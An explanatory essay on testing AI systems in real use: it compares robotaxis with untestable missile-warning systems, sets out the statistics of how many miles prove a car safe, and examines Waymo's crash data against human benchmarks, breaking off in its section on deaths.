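# Testing AI in real use: self-driving cars compared with warning systems that cannot be field-tested

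## What does a test in real use show, and which systems can have one?

A field test is a recorded trial of a system in the real conditions of its work. Carmakers, drug companies and software firms all run field tests because laboratory tests miss things such as rain on a lens, a cyclist on the wrong side of the road, or a cable that works loose after a year. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made field tests more important, since engineers cannot work out from the design alone how a system that learned from data will behave. Some systems can never have a full field test, and missile warning is the clearest example. Nuclear powers run networks of satellites, radars and computers to detect an incoming nuclear attack within minutes, but no such attack has ever happened.

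Self-driving cars improve by trial and error. When a car misreads something and crashes, engineers find the fault and change the software. The crash may be terrible for the people involved, but the harm is limited. Designers of a missile-warning system cannot improve it this way, because they can test it against an attack only in simulation. Its crews also have little to go on besides simulations. Bläsius and Siekmann (2021), in *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen* ("AI in military early-warning systems"), point out that sensor data give hints of a threat but never certainty, and that there are only a few minutes to judge them.

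Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon's working group on autonomous weapons policy, argued in a debate covered in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* that self-driving cars still make the occasional lethal mistake despite abundant data from real roads. For nuclear war, he said, there is thankfully no data at all. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who argued the other side, wanted AI in the warning chain because it could save time when an intercontinental missile takes half an hour at most to arrive.

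### From the bench to the open road

A self-driving car reaches the public in stages. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, arranges these stages.

Engineers start by testing components, such as a sensor, a brake actuator or a piece of code, on a bench against a written requirement. Waymo's cars, for example, carry duplicate braking and steering actuators, and a test can show whether the car still comes to a safe stop after one fails. Faults are easy to find at this stage because little else is running that could have caused them.

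Simulation runs the driving software in a virtual world. It can test thousands of encounters that would take far too long to meet on a road, including dangerous ones, without anyone getting hurt. By late 2020 Waymo had run billions of simulated miles. But software simulation cannot expose hardware failures or physical delays, as one practitioner explained to Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) for *In the Driver's Seat*, an interview study with one expert from each of nine companies.

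Closed-track tests use a real car and sensors on a real road surface, while staff control everything around the car. Staff can repeat the same dangerous lane change twenty times, changing one detail each time. *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022) reports that Waymo had completed more than 40,000 different scenarios on closed courses. Track results also help engineers build and check their simulation models.

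The next stage is supervised use on public roads, with a trained operator ready to take over. Webb and colleagues report that this driving reveals "previously unknown risks", which then become new scenarios for the track and the simulator. The operator's presence makes the results harder to interpret, because once she takes the wheel, nobody sees what the car would have done. Waymo's engineers rerun the moment in simulation to find out.

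Only in unsupervised use does the record belong to the system alone. The step also takes away a safeguard, and Waymo approached it slowly: of the more than 20 million miles its cars had driven themselves by September 2020, 74,000 were driverless. Public-road testing gives some of the most direct measures of a car's performance, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), but only within given operating conditions, meaning the roads, weather and speeds for which the designers intend the system. (Engineers call these the operational design domain.)

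Real projects are less orderly than this. The practitioners whom Song and colleagues interviewed return to earlier stages whenever the software changes. They also use each stage for different evidence, so a good result in simulation can't make up for a missing one on the road. The sample was small, with nine people, seven of them contacts of the researchers. Still, regulators have adopted much the same arrangement. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires manufacturers to test with a safety driver, then without one, before they apply to carry the public commercially. Each phase must cover 50,000 miles for a light vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy one. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use.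 An American motorist drives about 50,000 miles in four years, and proving safety statistically takes vastly more.

A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving in June 2026. They call for simulation, track tests and real-world trials, followed by continuous monitoring once the cars are on sale (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Japan's co-chair of the drafting group had told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle regulation. On this view, field testing continues for as long as the cars are in use. An official quoted in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, expects the "true test"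 of these systems to come from operational experience.

A missile-warning system can go through much of the same testing. Its makers can test a radar on the bench, simulate an attack and watch a test launch through the satellites, which is their closest equivalent to a closed track. The system then enters service, and crews watch its screens day and night. It is in real use, but the attack it was built to detect does not happen.

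### Counting failures

A record of use can serve as evidence only if it includes both the number of failures and the exposure, meaning the amount of use in which failures could have occurred. Exposure is usually miles for a car, and may be hours of monitoring or the number of alarms for a warning sensor. The failure rate is failures divided by exposure. A fleet with four crashes in two million miles has a failure rate of two per million miles, and a radar with three groundless alerts in 6,000 hours has a rate of one per 2,000 hours.

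A detection system can miss a real event, or it can give a false alarm, which is a warning of something that is not happening. A car that brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag is responding to a false alarm. ShakeAlert, the earthquake-warning network of the US Geological Survey (USGS), issued one on December 4, 2025, when phones received a warning of a magnitude-5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the alert to five seismometers. Faulty communications had produced false readings from three, a fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a town, had picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals failed to prevent the alert.

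A missed detection occurs when an event is happening and the system gives no warning. For example, a car drives into a parked fire engine because its software never registered the obstacle. For a warning sensor, the worst recent case comes from Türkiye in February 2023. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts, which uses the motion sensors in ordinary phones as a seismic network, detected the first major shock but estimated its magnitude at only 4.5 to 4.9, according to The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed*. The true magnitude was 7.8. Magnitude scales are logarithmic, so a gap of about three units means that the earthquake released about thirty thousand times more energy than the system estimated. Ten million people were within range, but the system sent only 469 warnings of the highest level, according to Eastern Eye's *Google apologises after earthquake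 alert failure*. Half a million people got a weaker alert that would not have woken them.

Designers cannot simply adjust an earthquake warning system to eliminate both missed alerts and false alarms. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) explains that the first seconds of shaking carry little information, but each further second of waiting leaves people with one second less of warning. Underestimating the earthquake leaves people in danger without an alert, while overestimating it causes false alarms that reduce trust.

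An event's base rate is how often it occurs, regardless of any alarm. For a city car, red lights have a high base rate and children running out from behind a van have a low one. Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, observes that an earthquake as strong as the one falsely reported in Nevada would have been among the strongest in the United States that year. No nuclear missile attack has occurred so far.

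Finally, testers can count a failure only if they have ground truth, meaning knowledge of what happened that doesn't come from the system under test. A collision leaves damage and perhaps a police report. After an earthquake alert, seismologists can check other instruments and ask people whether the ground shook.

### Four conditions for learning from use

Four conditions distinguish fairly well between cases where real use builds confidence in a system and cases where it does not. They are a working classification, not one set by a standard or regulator.

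A test in real use needs the critical situation to occur often enough for engineers to count events and learn from them. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that Android's network detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years of operation. Google's engineers could therefore keep correcting the system against real events, and the median error of its first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over that period. These are the company's own figures, but they are what one would expect from a system corrected against so many earthquakes.

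*People can survive a failure and correct its cause.* After the Nevada alert, USGS began to change how its software handles false triggers. After Türkiye, Google's engineers simulated the earthquake again and updated the algorithm. Missile warning systems have also had failures that people survived. bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence* notes that errors have repeatedly produced reports of nuclear attacks when there was no threat. In the best-known case, in September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite's report of five incoming missiles was false. Engineers can learn from a false alarm that people disbelieve, but if a government believes one and launches, there may be nobody left to correct the system.

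*The truth becomes known afterwards.* For cars, this usually happens within hours. The truth can also become known without being made public. Google took about two years to disclose how badly its alerts had failed in Türkiye, and until then outsiders could not judge the system by its hardest case.

A test in real use is a good guide to later performance only if future conditions resemble past ones. A good record in Phoenix is weak evidence about a city with snow. Waymo's practice reflects this. In each new area, it starts again with manual driving, then moves to automated driving with an operator on board, and removes the operator last. Scharre worries about a more serious form of this problem in warning systems. Their software could be accurate throughout peacetime and go wrong in a crisis, when the inputs are unlike any it has received before. Conditions are changing even in peacetime.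 Bläsius and Siekmann expect more drones, satellites and burning space debris to produce signals that are hard to interpret.

The table applies the conditions to four systems. The entries are judgements, and the airport row rests on general reasoning about how screening works.

| System | Occurs often enough? | Survivable and correctable? | Truth known afterwards? | Future like the past? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
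| Robotaxi | Yes for minor crashes, slowly for fatal ones | Mostly | Yes | Yes, within its operating conditions |
| Earthquake-warning network | Yes for small earthquakes, no for the largest | Yes, though a miss can cost lives | Yes | Mostly |
| Airport scanner | Yes for knives, no for bombs | Usually | Only for bags that staff search | Partly, since smugglers adapt |
| Missile-warning system | No | Only for alarms that people disbelieve | Yes, but too late after a missed attack | Doubtful |

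The scanner is hard to test in real use, even though it screens millions of passengers and most of its failures are harmless. When it misses a knife, nobody opens the bag, so the miss goes uncounted. Staff can count the knives they find but have no direct way to count the ones they miss, so a fall in the number found may mean fewer knives or a worse scanner. Separate trials, in which testers carry a known number of hidden items, can at least show how many of those items the scanner misses.

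Hardly any system gets the same answer in every column, or even a clear answer in one, because testability is a matter of degree and differs between parts of a system. Android's network shows how misleading an overall figure can be. Its median error of 0.25 mostly reflects modest earthquakes and would barely change if the system misjudged every giant one. The network did well when a magnitude-6.2 earthquake struck Türkiye in April 2025. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports 90% true positives and a precision (the share of alerts that were correct) of 99%. This is encouraging, but that earthquake released roughly 250 times less energy than the one the system had misjudged two years before, so the result doesn't show whether the repair works for very large earthquakes, where it matters most.

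Missile warning systems can also be tested only in part. Their operators can measure how often a sensor drops out, how long a message takes to reach the command centre, and how often the system mistakes sunlight, moonlight or a flock of birds for an attack, all of which have caused errors in the past. Years of quiet service are therefore decent evidence about false alarms in quiet years, but no evidence that the system would recognise a real attack. They may also do some harm, because a crew that has seen the computer get it right every day for ten years has less and less reason to check it. Scharre expects this, and cites fatal accidents in war, commercial aviation and highway driving in which people had trusted an automatic system too much.

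## How many miles would show that a self-driving car is safe?

Self-driving cars, unlike missile-warning systems, get plenty of real use, but fatal crashes are too rare for a small test fleet to show much about how often the cars would cause them. In 2013, traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. Even a car a hundred times as deadly as the average human driver would have about a 95% chance of completing one of California's 50,000-mile test phases without killing anyone.

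*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, calculates how many miles a self-driving car would have to drive to show that it is safe. The answers range from 1.6 million to more than 200 billion, depending on which failures the tester counts and what she wants to prove.

### Miles without a failure

The simplest case is testing whether a car's failure rate is no higher than some limit, using a driving record with no failures. Suppose the car has the same chance F of failing in every mile, and each mile is independent of the others. Its chance of driving one mile without failing is R = 1 − F, which engineers call its reliability, and its chance of driving n miles without failing is Rⁿ.

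A bad car can have a lucky run, so the tester needs to know how lucky it would have to be. If she sets R at the limit, Rⁿ is the chance that a car exactly at the limit would still produce a clean record. Her confidence C is the remainder:

C = 1 − Rⁿ

Solving for the number of miles gives:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For deaths, F is 0.0000000109. At 95% confidence, the top of the fraction is ln(0.05), or about −3, and the bottom is almost exactly −0.0000000109. Dividing gives 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

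When F is small, ln(1 − F) is very close to −F, so the formula simplifies to n ≈ 3/F. Equivalently, after n trials with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Google's test cars, for instance, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 without a fatal crash. Dividing 3 by 1.3 million gives an upper limit of about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than 200 times the human rate. The record therefore could not show whether the cars were safer than human drivers or far more dangerous.

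The 95% confidence level is a convention. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% for vehicle components, which would lower the requirement from 275 million miles to 64 million, while 99% would raise it to about 420 million. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, explain that at the 95% level, a car worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. This doesn't make the car 95% likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the car was safe.

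### Measuring a rate and proving an improvement

A large enough fleet will eventually kill someone, even if it is much safer than human drivers. The tester then has to estimate the death rate from a count, and counts vary by chance. If she expects x deaths, the count will typically be off by about the square root of x, so the error shrinks in proportion as the count grows. At 95% confidence the relative margin is 1.96/√x. To bring it down to 20%, she needs:

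x = (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths

At the human death rate, the same 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to accumulate 96 deaths, which would take 400 years. Safer cars would take even longer to reach 96 deaths, so their death rate would be harder to measure.

To show that a car is better than human drivers, the tester has to guard against two mistakes. She may declare the car safer when it isn't, and Kalra and Paddock hold that risk to 5%. She may also fail to detect an improvement that is real. The chance of detecting it is the statistical power of the test, which they set at 80%. If H is the human rate and V is the vehicle's true rate, the distance is:

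n = V × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − V)]²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% power. If a car is 20% safer than human drivers, V is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and the formula gives 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would kill about 124 people and the car about 99. A tester who accepted 50% power could stop at 5 billion miles but would miss the improvement half the time.

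Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so estimating their rates takes fewer miles. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results at 95% confidence, with the rate for human drivers per 100 million miles at the top of each column.

| What the miles must show | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, so a rate no worse than human | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
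| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than human, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars could drive the 3.9 million miles in two months. A good injury record may not be evidence of a low death rate, though, because a car can be very good at avoiding minor collisions in city traffic and still make a rare mistake at 65 miles per hour.

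Companies can count many more disengagements, the moments when a human driver takes over from the software, but the same problem affects these counts. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, doubt that near-accidents are a good guide to accidents in difficult, rare situations. Zhao and colleagues add that companies under pressure to reduce disengagements may lower the count instead of improving safety.

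### The size of the improvement

The number of miles needed depends heavily on how much safer the car is than human drivers, which nobody knows in advance. The formula divides by the gap between the two rates and squares the result, so a small gap requires a very long test. Showing that a car is only 5% safer would take 215 billion miles, a figure Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous".

The formula is unreliable for much safer cars. It approximates the distribution of deaths with a bell curve, which Kalra and Paddock say works when the tester expects more than 30 failures. For a car 80% safer than human drivers, the formula gives 177 million miles. That is too low, because even a record with no deaths needs 275 million miles.

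An exact calculation uses the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events are rare and independent. Over about 580 million miles, human drivers would kill 6.3 people on average. A self-driving car that was no safer would kill two or fewer only 5% of the time. A car that was 80% safer would kill 1.3 people on average, and two or fewer 87% of the time. A test that the car passes if it kills two or fewer people therefore has more than the 80% power the tester wanted.

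She could stop sooner by allowing fewer deaths, but good cars would then fail more often. If she allows one death, 435 million miles are enough, and the power is 75%. If she allows none, the 275 million miles mentioned earlier are enough, but the power drops to 55%, so a car five times as safe as human drivers would fail almost half the time.

| True improvement on human drivers | Miles needed | Calculation |
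|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion | Kalra and Paddock |
| 20% | 11 billion | Kalra and Paddock |
| 50% | 1.8 billion | Own, exact counts, up to 12 deaths allowed |
| 80% | 580 million | Own, exact counts, up to 2 deaths allowed |

All four rows use 95% confidence and at least 80% power. Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would still need 26 years to drive the miles in the bottom row. A fleet of 5,000 cars at the same pace could do it in about six months. If its cars really are much safer, a large commercial service might therefore be able to prove it where a test fleet can't, but only after the public had started riding in them.

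A regulator could also set a lower standard. Kalra and Paddock suggest that a test might need fewer miles if people accepted cars that they expected to be safer than human drivers but that could, at worst, be slightly more dangerous.

### What the calculations assume

Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that the human benchmark, which these results treat as known and fixed, is uncertain and changes over time. American traffic deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so the benchmark could change again while a fleet was still collecting miles. Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. The official rate is 190 crashes per 100 million miles, but the true rate might be 382. If so, a company that records every minor crash could look no better than human drivers even if its cars crash half as often. Allowing for these uncertainties would mean driving more miles.

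The 1.09 figure also covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the average. Kalra and Paddock used it because they had in mind a car that could drive anywhere. A robotaxi that stays on city streets needs a benchmark from similar streets.

The formulas also assume that failures are independent. But every car in a fleet may run the same software, so a fault that appears in thick fog could affect 20 cars on one foggy morning. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, note that crash counts often vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. Their model starts with a range of possible failure rates, described by two numbers, α and β, with an average rate of α/β. The starting values act like α failures in β imaginary tests. If testers then see k failures in n real tests,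 α becomes α + k and β becomes β + n.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers an assessor who doubts that failures are independent and interprets each run as sceptically as her evidence allows. As the record without failures gets longer, her confidence in the software rises at first, but later falls and approaches zero. A very long record without failures may mean that the software is good or that conditions have been easy throughout, and she can't tell which.

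Easy conditions also distort the record. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a company can collect miles with little effort on empty roads, where other drivers never challenge the software. Morton and colleagues assume that testing covers all operating conditions evenly, and warn that favouring some situations may lead to wrong conclusions.

Software updates are the most awkward problem, because companies keep making them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and were promoting a mathematical model of safe driving as an alternative to counting miles. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours and concluded that it would take more than 30 million miles to show that a car was as safe as a human driver. This is far below 275 million, mostly because they assumed an accident rate about three times as high per mile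 and left out the factor of three that gives 95% confidence. They wanted cars a thousand times safer than human drivers, which would raise the distance to 30 billion miles.

They think the count of miles has to start again if someone changes even a single line of the planning software, since nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new failure.

This is strict, and some changes matter less than others. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why even a repair can undo earlier confidence. A repair may fail to remove the fault, or it may add a new one that is worse, with no limit on how much worse. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. After a fatal crash, a company will usually have to repair the fault, and its earlier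 mileage will then be weaker evidence that the car is safe.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before self-driving cars existed. Littlewood and Strigini report that a common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. An aircraft has many critical systems, so the overall risk is higher.

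In the 1993 NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test life-critical software. They assumed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testing one copy of the system would take about 1.1 million years to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and one failure is hardly enough to measure a failure rate.

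Cars are a slightly easier case. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one in ten million per hour. At 25 miles per hour, human drivers cause about 2.7 deaths per ten million hours, which is just above that limit. A car 80% safer would be below it, at about 0.5, but a large fleet can still drive enough miles to test for that rate. Showing that a car meets the airliner's rate of one failure per billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure by the 3/n shortcut, or 75 billion miles at the same speed.

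Engineers have tried to avoid the wait by extrapolating from a program's improvement. They run the program until it fails, fix the fault, run it again, and fit a curve, called a reliability growth model, to the failure record. Butler and Finelli applied one to an experimental program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 98% to below 0.1% over its first six repairs. The curve suggested that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

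Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in the testing of a real command-and-control system. By the 130th failure, engineers had spent nearly 12 times as long on testing as they had by the 40th, but the average time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. Engineers tend to find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults appear less and less often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

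Butler and Finelli allow for an exception. If a system gets one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Real-time control software is rarely like this, and the tester would also have to know the right answer to every input.

An airliner's software may be as reliable as its makers claim, but counting failures can't show this within anyone's lifetime. The extra confidence has to come from other kinds of evidence.

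### Adding what engineers knew before the test

Before a car goes on the road, engineers have reviewed its design and tested its parts, and they may have verified a simple backup system that stops the car when the main software fails. The formulas above leave out what engineers learn from this work.

Bayesian inference can include what an assessor already knows before the test. She states how probable she finds each possible failure rate, then updates those probabilities with the test results. But hardly anyone can honestly give a probability for every possible rate. Many assessors choose a convenient probability curve instead, and when the test produces few or no failures, the shape of that curve can determine the conclusion.

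Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem. Researchers had already applied it in fields such as nuclear safety, to tests that ended without a failure. Zhao and colleagues extended it to self-driving cars, which do sometimes fail, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) developed that version further. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend. In the paper's example, she is 90% confident before any road test that the car has met its engineering goal of killing a hundredth as many people per mile as human drivers do. She also accepts that no car can be perfect, since a tyre may burst on a motorway.

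Many sets of probabilities fit these statements, and the method finds the one that gives the claim the least support. If the road test produces no deaths, in this worst case the car either exactly meets its goal or is just slightly worse than the limit the assessor wants to rule out.

To test the claim that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, the assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the good car. For 95% confidence she needs odds of 19 to 1, so a clean record must be 19/9, or about 2.1, times as likely with the good car as with the bad one. The good car would almost certainly have a clean record over tens of millions of miles. The bad car's chance of a clean record falls by about 1% with every million miles, so the ratio reaches 2.1 after 69 million miles. This is about a quarter of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's method requires.

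An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and needs the clean record to be 171 times as likely, which takes 476 million miles. By the same formula, someone who starts at even odds needs about 273 million miles, almost exactly the number the simpler method gives.

The requirement falls to 69 million miles because the assessor was already 90% sure that the car was a hundred times safer than a human driver. The driving only raised her confidence from 90% to 95%, so the result is only as reliable as the design reviews and verification behind the 90%. That evidence may be good for a simple backup system, but Zhao and colleagues concede that engineers still cannot prove a design correct for the learned software at the core of the car.

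Under the conservative method, no amount of driving without a death can support a claim stronger than the original goal, because the assessor never gave a reason to believe one. Deaths also greatly increase the miles required. Under Kalra and Paddock's method, a car 20% safer than human drivers would be expected to cause roughly 43 deaths over 5 billion miles. With 43 deaths, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles to support the same claim. Its worst case assumes that a good car is almost perfect and would hardly ever kill anyone, so deaths are strong evidence that the car is not good.

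The 2020 version also gives a less drastic answer to the problem of updates. Suppose the old software has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If engineers are certain that the new software is no worse, the old miles count in full and the new software needs no further driving to support the claim. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles of its own. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old software needed.

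The company appears to be worse off for having tested the old version because the assessor is less sure about the new one. She had strong evidence beforehand that the old version had met its engineering goal, but she has only a moderate belief that the new one is no worse. If the company can make the original case again for the new version, it could start from scratch and would need 69 million miles. The same numbers apply to a move from one city to another.

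### When the log does not say how the system failed

Even a cautious method can mislead if the log doesn't record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor, software in the car that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can raise a false alarm and brake for no reason, or miss a danger and allow the manoeuvre, but a basic log may record only that it failed.

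Salako and Muhammad apply conservative Bayesian inference to logs with and without these labels. They start from a similar assumption of 90% confidence that the monitor meets its target, and they count decisions instead of miles. If the monitor makes no mistakes, both logs give the same result because there is nothing to label.

They then calculate how many further correct decisions would restore 95% confidence if the monitor made one mistake just after the assessor had reached it. After about 900 billion correct decisions before the mistake, an assessor with a labelled log may need about 10 trillion more, roughly a thousand times as many as the unlabelled log appears to require.

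In one version of the calculation, no number of correct decisions is enough. Here the assessor has evidence about the total failure rate but not about each type of failure, so she can't rule out that a good monitor would practically never miss a danger. If the monitor she is assessing then misses one, the most sceptical explanation is that it was never good and had been lucky until then. If she has evidence that even good monitors occasionally fail in both ways, the number needed is finite, though still very large.

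So the assessor with less information reaches the more reassuring conclusion. She assumed the worst about the monitor's failure rate, but not about which mistakes it had made. Salako and Muhammad call such conclusions "dangerously optimistic". Two unlabelled failures could be two false alarms, two missed detections, or one of each. They recommend that the assessor repeat the calculation for every possible combination and report the lowest confidence.

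The decision counts are illustrations, because nobody has worked out how to convert them into crashes per mile, and they hold only between major software updates. Better logs would help more than a better formula, but some of the labels are hard to get. Engineers can watch what happens after the monitor allows a manoeuvre, but when it brakes, they have to reconstruct what would otherwise have happened, as they do when a test driver takes the wheel. Errors in that reconstruction make the label less reliable.

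## What has driving on public roads shown so far?

Google's test cars took six years to drive 1.3 million miles, with a person always ready to take over. Waymo now counts rider-only miles, which its cars drive with no human driver. The cars drive many of these miles empty, on the way to the next customer. The total reached one million in early 2023, when Waymo (2023) reported two collisions of the kind people normally report to the police. It rose to 22.2 million by June 2024 (The Verge Today) and to 127 million by September 2025 (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025).

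Waymo's latest safety data, published on September 24, 2026, covers 271.3 million miles through June. The previous release, Waymo (2026), covered 220 million miles through March, so the fleet was adding more than half a million miles a day. At that rate, it drives 1.3 million miles in less than three days.

By Kalra and Paddock's calculations, 271.3 million miles are enough to show an injury rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, but far too few to show a death rate 20% lower.

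### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers on similar roads. Police and robotaxi companies record crashes so differently that most of the work is making their data comparable.

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. Since 2021, the Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and NHTSA publishes the reports. Waymo counts crashes that injured anyone, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. For the last group, it requests the police report and checks whether an officer recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. Waymo includes crashes no matter who caused them. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because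 police databases don't count vehicles that weren't touched either.

The human crash rates come from state records of police-reported crashes and of miles driven in the same counties. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the reported human injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate and may not fit every city. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

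A second adjustment accounts for where the cars drive, since busy city centres have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. Suppose human drivers have five crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs. If they divide their miles evenly between the two, they average three. But if Waymo drives 80% of its miles downtown, its benchmark should be 4.2 crashes per million miles (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1). Waymo makes this calculation for small areas across each city.

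Waymo also excludes freeways from the benchmark because its cars have driven few miles on them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means the results don't measure the risk of a freeway trip.

Finally, the two rates have to count the same thing. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company usually has only one of its cars in a crash, so Waymo compares crashed vehicles per mile for its cars and for human drivers. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the 1.9 would understate the human rate by about 40%.

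### The results and how certain they are

Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer with any injury. It puts the reduction in serious crashes at 55, or 94.82% before rounding, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 (55 / 0.9482) and Waymo had about three.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
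|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

With only three serious crashes, luck matters a good deal. The exact Poisson method gives a 95% range of 0.6 to 8.8 for the average number of serious crashes such a fleet would have over this distance. Compared with the 58 expected, that is a reduction of 85% to 99%. The range doesn't account for errors in the benchmark or missing records. When Waymo can't get a police report before publication, it marks the severity of the crash as unknown. If three such crashes later proved to be serious, the count would double to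 six, but the reduction would still be about 90%.

Luck mattered even more in the early studies. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo against 2.80 for human drivers. Waymo's rate came from three crashes in 7.14 million miles. Its rate is now 0.67, but that doesn't mean the cars have become worse, because three crashes over that distance are compatible with any rate from about 0.09 to 1.2, and Waymo has since broadened its definition of an injury crash and added cities.

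The weakest result is for front-to-rear crashes, in which one vehicle runs into the back of another. Waymo had 48% fewer of these with an injury and 41% fewer with an airbag deployment, and they now make up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes. A car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front but has little control over the driver behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) separated the two roles and found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of others 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second figure counts against the common suspicion that robotaxis cause such crashes by braking unpredictably, though that may happen in single cases.

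The reduction also differs by city, mostly because the human benchmark varies so much. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates in the two cities are 0.67 and 0.56. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes expected of human drivers, so an error in that city's benchmark would affect the overall figure, but only a very large one would reverse it. If human drivers in San Francisco crashed half as often as Waymo assumes, the overall reduction would still be about three quarters.

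### Deaths

Human drivers would have killed about three people over 271.3 million miles at the national fatality rate that Kalra and Paddock used, though that rate is only a rough benchmark for a city robotaxi.

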